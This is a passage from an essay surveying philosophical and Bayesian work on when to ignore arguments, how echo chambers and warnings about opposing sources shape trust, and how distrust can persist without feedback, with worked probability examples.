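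Everyone accepts that you can sometimes know a conclusion is false without finding the mistake in the argument for it. A schoolchild who can't find the division by zero in a trick proof that 1 = 0 still knows that 1 isn't 0, and people who have never found the mistake in Zeno's arguments against motion still know that things move. Fantl calls an argument "apparently flawless" if someone has spent real time on it, finds each step compelling and can't locate an error. He defines being open-minded towards an argument as being willing to become less confident in your own view if you find the argument apparently flawless.

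He then extends the point to controversial subjects:

1. On any controversial question, clever people have a motive to construct convincing arguments for the wrong side, and someone without special training won't be able to fault all of them.
2. So a layperson who knows something controversial should already expect that an apparently flawless argument against it could easily exist.
3. If her support was strong enough for knowledge when she expected such an argument, it will often be strong enough after she meets one.

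Fantl illustrates the third step with *The Lord of the Rings*. Sam Gamgee looks into a magic mirror, sees trouble in his homeland and wants to go back. Galadriel points out that he already knew evil things might be happening there, and hadn't wanted to go back before he looked.

Tom's case differs on this point. The librarian had no reason to expect an alibi, so hearing one should make her less confident. Fantl's layperson would probably have met the argument whether or not she was right.

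When someone can't find a flaw in an argument against her view, how much her confidence should fall depends on how well she can judge such arguments. Fantl discusses statistical reviews of controlled experiments that seem to show psychic powers. Suppose two people are each 99% sure that no such powers exist, and neither can find a flaw in such a review. The first has no statistical training, and would find 90% of sound reviews flawless but also 80% of misleading ones. The likelihood ratio is 90/80, about 1.1, so she should remain almost 99% sure. The second is a statistician, who would also find 90% of sound reviews flawless but only 5% of misleading ones. Her ratio is 90/5, or 18, so her confidence should drop to about 85%.

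The person who knows less has less reason to change her mind, perverse as that sounds, because her failure to spot an error is weak evidence that there isn't one. Fantl also requires that her original belief rest on something she *can* judge. He adds that authors who explain their opponents' case and teach readers the relevant background make their own arguments harder to dismiss, because those readers can no longer blame ignorance for failing to find an error. If the podcast host taught his audience how to read a trial, the listener would have to take his next argument from a trial more seriously.

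In the second half of the book, Fantl argues that if you know an argument is misleading, you normally shouldn't engage with it open-mindedly, since that would mean being willing to move towards a falsehood. He thinks engaging with a closed mind is often bad too, because you may have to pretend that you could be persuaded or be openly disrespectful. He makes exceptions, such as correcting errors that are easy to correct. Aird's doctoral thesis, *Fighting falsity* (2025), urges caution for a different reason: someone who argues badly with a climate change sceptic may cause bystanders to lose knowledge they had. But Aird thinks censorship can't be used safely, so he doesn't argue for silencing people.

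### Who may use Fantl's rule

John Stuart Mill, whom Fantl quotes, held that someone who can't refute the other side's reasons should suspend judgement. That is too strict, since most people can't refute the arguments that nothing moves and would have to suspend judgement about motion.

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes a more troublesome case. Someone thought carefully about government spending and economic growth fifteen years ago, but has since been busy with a job and a family. An online search now turns up hundreds of relevant articles and books, and some of the recent ones evidently challenge the person's old view. Ballantyne thinks it is often no longer rational to keep a belief in this situation. Fantl is more optimistic, and notes that nobody has to read large amounts of Holocaust-denial literature to go on knowing that the Holocaust happened.

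Both seem right about their own examples. The right response depends on whether the unread material would have looked different if the reader were wrong. Holocaust deniers would have written their books regardless of the evidence, so the existence of those books is almost no evidence against her view. Most economists would have written different papers if government spending had turned out to have different effects, so a large literature on the subject is a reason to look at what it concludes, or at least to hold the old view less firmly.

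The greater difficulty is that Holocaust deniers can adopt the same policy. Fantl's rule doesn't permit this, because it applies only to people who *know*, and nobody can know something false. But a denier feels as though he knows, and will follow the rule as confidently as a historian. Fantl could fairly answer that people misapply every rule, including "weigh the evidence". But someone who weighs evidence badly may do better next time because he still receives it, which is no longer true of someone who wrongly applies Fantl's rule. Fantl may be right about who is entitled to stop listening, but a person can't tell whether she is one of them from how sure she feels.

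### Epistemic learned helplessness

Scott Alexander, in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), recommends refusal to people who can't tell good arguments from bad ones. A friend in business had complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of accepting the conclusion of a valid argument even when they didn't like it. On reflection, Alexander thought this a terrible skill for most people to have.

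Alexander had once read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around catastrophes that he blamed on the planet Venus. Velikovsky seemed obviously right, then his critics did, then his replies to them, and so on. The cycle ended when Alexander read other cranks, who were each convincing but contradicted one another. Since they couldn't all be right, he concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and decided to accept what the professors say. The title refers to animals in psychology experiments that stop trying to escape after finding that nothing they do helps.

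The reasoning is sound in terms of likelihood ratios. If false arguments on a subject convince Alexander as often as true ones do, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change his opinion. Fantl's layperson, whose ratio is 1.1, should barely change hers.

However, with a ratio of 1, people keep their bad opinions as well as their good ones. If Alexander had adopted the policy after finishing Velikovsky and before opening the critics, he would have remained a Velikovskian. The policy worked because he also decided whom to believe, but some people who can't judge arguments can't judge authorities either. Someone who has learned that she can't evaluate ancient history may also stop trying on subjects where she could do quite well, such as whether a landlord's excuse makes sense.

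Alexander accepts that some people must keep taking strange arguments seriously, because otherwise nobody would discover when the accepted view is wrong. He is glad they do, although he thinks they are more likely to end up believing in Velikovsky or homeopathy.

### Bubbles and echo chambers

Fantl and Alexander describe individuals who decide for themselves what to ignore, but communities can also teach their members whom to ignore. Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes two ways a group can be cut off from other views. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear those views. For example, someone who gets the news from Facebook friends chosen for being fun may never come across certain facts, even if no one intends it. In an echo chamber, members hear outsiders but have already been taught not to believe them. Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community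 with a large gap in trust between members and non-members, where joining requires agreeing with core beliefs that include reasons for the gap.

When someone in a bubble meets an outsider, they have no particular reason to reject what the outsider says, so exposure is usually enough to burst the bubble. Someone in an echo chamber immediately discounts what outsiders say. Nguyen therefore objects when researchers claim to refute both ideas by showing that liberals and conservatives visit many of the same news sites. Such data are evidence against bubbles but not against echo chambers, because people can read a newspaper every day and disbelieve all of it.

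In real echo chambers, he says, members usually also hold beliefs that lead them to treat disagreement as evidence for their views. His example is Pizzagate, the false theory that a pizza restaurant in Washington was the centre of a child-trafficking ring. One believer, Edgar Welch, entered the restaurant with a rifle to investigate, found no captive children and surrendered. Members of the online forum where the theory had developed decided that Welch was a paid actor and that the conspiracy must be powerful to have staged the incident.

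Nguyen says that once members have accepted the reasons for distrust, their later beliefs and actions are surprisingly close to rational. That seems too kind to the forum. If there was no trafficking ring, Welch was certain to find nothing, so his report can't have been more likely if the ring existed. Its likelihood ratio was therefore at most 1. The members could explain why they hadn't changed their minds by supposing that the conspirators had staged it, but they had no reason to become *more* confident.

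People outside echo chambers also discredit others in advance. Nguyen admits to using litmus tests. If someone favours therapy to change people's sexual orientation, he stops believing that person on any social or moral question. He also points out that opponents of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have done well to believe that most people around them were corrupt and untrustworthy. Whether such distrust leads people towards the truth depends on whether its targets deserve it, which can't be judged from the structure of the distrust alone.

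### Warnings about what others will say

A speaker can build this distrust by telling people in advance what others will say. Begby (2021), in *Evidential Preemption*, examines statements of the form "others will tell you this, but I tell you that". The speaker warns the audience that they will meet evidence against the claim, and implies that this evidence is misleading or that the speaker has already taken it into account. The podcast host would be preempting the pharmacist if he said, "Your pharmacist will tell you this doesn't work, but I'm telling you it does."

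Begby argues that the warning can make it rational to ignore the pharmacist. Anyone justified in taking the host's word is also justified in trusting his assessment of the evidence, including the evidence he mentions and dismisses. And evidence that someone expects has less power to change her mind than evidence that surprises her. Begby calls the manipulative use of such warnings "epistemic grooming", but thinks they can also help people with limited knowledge make sense of complicated evidence.

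Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, replies that the warning itself gives the listener reason to trust the speaker less. If a stranger says, "Others may tell you it is 4 PM, but it is 2 PM," you should trust the stranger less than if you had heard only the time. The host's warning works the same way. Say the listener thinks the tablet is 20% likely to work and gives the host's recommendation a likelihood ratio of 4, which would raise her to 50%. She gives the pharmacist's opinion the same weight in the other direction. Once the host tells her what the pharmacist thinks, she should go straight back to 20%, because staying at 50% would leave the pharmacist's opinion out. When she later visits the pharmacy, she learns nothing new, as Begby predicts, but only because she has already counted that opinion.

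Butzer accepts that an expert's warning can seem to work. If a law professor says that people will disagree with her about a court ruling, her student can reasonably ignore pundits who do. But the student could have ignored them without the warning, because the professor's expertise was already the reason to believe her over them. If she warns that *other law professors* will disagree, she gives the student a reason to doubt her.

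Another philosopher, Thomas Kelly, objected that preemption would make beliefs depend on who spoke first. Suppose two equally good experts would each warn you about the other, and you toss a coin to decide which to visit. It would be absurd to end up believing whichever expert the coin picked. Begby agreed about this case, but defended preemption where the hearer has good reason to trust one expert and knows nothing about the other. Butzer answered that the hearer should still give news of a disagreement some weight as soon as she hears it, though perhaps not much.

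Butzer seems right about bare warnings, but a warning that comes with a reason is different. Before a vaccination campaign, a nurse might warn patients that they will see headlines like the Chicago Tribune's about the healthy doctor who died, and explain that some such deaths would happen by chance. The patients can check this reasoning. The host gives no reason for his warning. If he adds that drug companies pay pharmacists to say so, he has at least made a claim that the listener can look into.

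A speaker also shouldn't gain credit merely because their warning comes true. Nguyen imagines a cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the group, and that outsiders will deny it. When they do, the followers think the leader has been proved right. Nguyen allows that the denial gives them some reason to trust the leader more, but that reason is very weak, because outsiders would deny the claim just as firmly if there were no ghosts.

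### When trust follows belief

People can come to distrust a good source even if no leader warns them against it. Suppose a source is equally likely to be 90% accurate or pure noise, meaning it asserts true and false claims equally often. It asserts a claim that Maya already thought was 90% likely and Ben thought was 10% likely.

If the source is accurate, Maya would expect it to assert the claim with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it is noise, the probability is 0.5. So her probability that the source is accurate becomes 0.82/(0.82 + 0.5), or 62%. Ben would expect an accurate source to assert the claim with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so his probability that it is accurate becomes 0.18/(0.18 + 0.5), or 26%. Both calculated correctly from the same statement, but Maya now trusts the source more and Ben trusts it less.

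If the source asserts four more claims about which they disagree just as strongly, and each of them treats the five questions as unrelated, the gap becomes enormous:

| | Maya | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the source at first | 50% | 50% |
| Trust after one disputed claim | 62% | 26% |
| Belief in that claim, before and after | 90%, then 95% | 10%, then 21% |
| Trust after five disputed claims | 92% | 0.6% |
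| Belief in a new claim both thought 50% likely, once the source asserts it | 87% | 50% |

The last row is the most worrying. The new claim could be about a subject on which Maya and Ben have never disagreed, but Maya now nearly believes it on the source's word, while Ben ignores it.

Noor and Yang (2026) model such people in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*. Their reader gives some weight, τ, to the source being as accurate as it claims, and the remaining weight, 1 − τ, to an alternative. She then applies Bayes' rule to the mixture. Maya and Ben start with τ = ½, so they treat the first claim as coming from a source that is 70% accurate, the average of 90% and 50%. After each report, they shift weight towards whichever possibility made the report more likely. An economist who believed the source's account of itself would think Ben was underreacting to good evidence, but he is reacting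 correctly to evidence he doesn't fully trust. Noor and Yang show that a form of confirmation bias follows from the model, and cite an experiment in which 95% of subjects behaved as though they didn't fully trust what they had been told about their information.

In this model it also matters how surprising a message is. Noor and Yang's example is an email from a work acquaintance asking for money. Suppose the reader is 90% sure that the account is genuine. A genuine acquaintance would send such an email 0.8% of the time when in trouble and 0.2% of the time otherwise, while a scammer would send it 5% of the time in either case. If the account were certainly genuine, the email would be four times as likely when the acquaintance is in trouble as when they are not. Allowing for a scammer, it is only about 1.8 times as likely, because the request is so odd that it suggests a scam.

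Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, simulated people repeatedly revising their trust in this way. They distinguish two ways of learning how reliable a source is. A doctor can check pregnancy tests against who later turned out to be pregnant. Ben has no outcomes to check, so he uses his own beliefs. In their new simulations, groups of 50 agents occasionally received evidence about a true claim and passed their opinions on to their neighbours. Some agents revised their trust in each source according to whether it agreed with them, and others never changed their trust.

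When the evidence was right two thirds of the time, the agents who revised their trust got closer to the truth at first, on average, but then fell behind those with fixed trust. In some runs they split permanently into opposing camps, although none of them preferred one belief over another. Earlier simulations of isolated agents found little difference between the two kinds, though fixed trust did slightly better when the sources were good. Revising trust did somewhat better when the agents started with accurate background knowledge. These agents are simpler than people and treat their neighbours' opinions as independent when they aren't, so the simulations show that polarisation can arise without bias, but not how often it does.

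The camps can be stable because agents may come to regard a source as reliably *wrong* and so move away from what it says. Suppose Maya and Ben had thought the source equally likely to be right 90% of the time or wrong 90% of the time. After one disputed claim, Maya would be 82% confident that the source was usually right, and Ben 18%. If it then asserted something both thought 50% likely, Maya would raise her estimate to 76% and Ben would lower his to 24%. Under the original assumptions, Ben's opinion never moved away from what the source said.

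### When distrust is rational and still wrong

If the source was in fact 90% accurate and all five of its disputed claims were true, Ben is wrong about the source and the claims even though every step of his calculation was correct. His only fault is his starting opinions, and he may not be to blame for those. Nguyen imagines a teenager who grows up in an echo chamber and trusts her parents and teachers, as any child would. Later she energetically seeks out new sources, checks each one against what she already believes, and rejects those that fail. She is behaving much as a good investigator would, but her investigations lead her further from the truth.

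Begby (2022), in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, goes further, arguing that people who build echo chambers may be reasoning well. Everyone has to rely on others, and public debate is full of noise and deliberate falsehood. If you have good evidence for a belief, you should think that someone who shares it is more likely to be a competent judge than someone who rejects it. People who disagree with you on question after question will then seem systematically mistaken. Begby accepts that the public suffers when everybody reasons like this, but he thinks an echo chamber may be an individual's best defence against misinformation.

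Maya and Ben's first step supports Begby, but people can easily go on to count the same evidence twice. After the first disputed claim, Maya trusts the source at 62% and believes the claim at 95%. If she then updated again because a source she trusts at 62% agrees with her, she would reach 98% without having learned anything new. Nguyen gives a similar warning about someone who chooses friends *because* they favour the Paleo diet and is then reassured that they all recommend it.

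Ben also treated his five opinions as separate, but people often acquire opinions in bundles. If he took all five from his father, they may well be right or wrong together. Suppose he gives the whole bundle a 10% chance of being wrong. A source that answered at random would contradict all five only about 3% of the time, while an accurate source would do so about 6% of the time. Five disagreements should therefore raise Ben's trust in the source to 65%, and he should think it about 69% likely that his father was wrong on all five.

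This reversal depends on Ben's alternative being that the source answers at random. If he instead suspects it is a partisan that would have contradicted all five regardless, his trust falls to 6%. That may help explain why people defending a bundle of beliefs so often describe their opponents as organised rather than muddled. Ben should therefore investigate whether the source ever contradicts its own side.

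### Missing feedback

Everyone in these examples keeps hearing the source, but people who distrust a source usually stop listening, so they don't get the chance to reconsider. Jerker Denrell studied the equivalent in personal relationships in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005). We tend to avoid people who made a bad first impression, so we don't find out if it was misleading. We do meet people again after a good impression, which lets us correct it if it was wrong. Impressions therefore end up too negative on average, even if people judge each encounter fairly. Denrell suggested that this partly explains why people think better of members of their own group, whom they keep meeting whether they like them or not.

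Suppose half of a podcast's episodes are good, and 100 people each try one. Fifty hear a bad episode and never listen again. The other fifty keep listening and learn that half the episodes are good. If each person rates the podcast by the share of good episodes they have heard, the average rating is 25%, when the true share is 50%. The people who left rate the podcast too low, and in the long run nobody rates it too high to balance them.

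In *Why So Cynical?* (2010), Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning tested how feedback affects cynicism. Participants watched short videos of people and decided whether to trust each one in a game where that person could return their trust or keep the money. Participants generally underestimated how many people would prove trustworthy, even when accurate guesses earned them money. Those who then learned how everyone had behaved, including the people they had declined to trust, became less cynical. Those who learned only about the people they had trusted, as happens in ordinary life, did not.

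The experiment concerned honesty with money, not knowledge of medicine, but feedback is missing in the same way. The listener finds out if a tablet she bought on a host's recommendation fails, but she may never learn that a host she ignored was right.

### Testing a source again

The obvious remedy is to go back occasionally. If the fifty people who left the podcast each tried one more episode a year later, about 25 would hear a good one. If those 25 then kept listening, the average rating would rise from 25% to 37.5%. Another try by the other 25 would raise it to almost 44%. Each round halves the remaining error and takes one episode per person. Going back is least useful when the first impression was based on a long record.

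However, going back doesn't help if she judges the new episode the way she judged the old ones. If Ben returns and hears another claim that he thinks is only 10% likely, he will trust the source even less. He has to choose claims that something other than his own opinion will settle, as with a pregnancy test, and wait for the result. Each claim that proves true multiplies the odds that the source is accurate by 1.8. Starting from 0.6%, it would take nine correct claims in a row to bring his trust above 50%, and each error would cancel about three of them. The claims should also be close to the subject in dispute, so it would help the podcast listener to write down which remedies the host expects to succeed in trials this year.

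Ben can do a quicker check by asking how he would rate the source if he had started out 50% confident in each disputed claim. The five claims would then tell him nothing about the source, because an accurate source and a noisy one would be equally likely to assert them, so his trust in it would stay at 50%. His actual trust is 0.6%. The whole difference comes from his prior opinions about the claims, so it is only as justified as his reasons for holding them. If he distrusted the source because trials had refuted five of its claims, he would still distrust it after this check.

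Nguyen describes a much more drastic version of this, the "social epistemic reboot". A member of an echo chamber would set aside all her beliefs, including those about whom to trust, and start again, giving every source the same tentative trust. In theory, it would then no longer matter which sources she had heard first. In practice, it is hard to imagine anyone doing this, and it would expose her to every plausible crank, as Alexander was exposed to Velikovsky's rivals. She would also need a reason to try, and an echo chamber gives its members ways to explain away anything that might provide one.

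Nguyen's one real example is Derek Black, whose father was a neo-Nazi and who was already well known on white nationalist radio as a teenager. When Black went to college, almost everyone there shunned him. Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish student, befriended him instead, inviting him to Shabbat dinners and over time winning his trust. Black eventually left the movement and spent years rebuilding his view of the world from sources he had grown up dismissing. A single case can't show how often this works, and Nguyen leaves open how anyone could reliably create such trust. Stevenson also took on a burden that few people would accept and nobody could reasonably demand of him.
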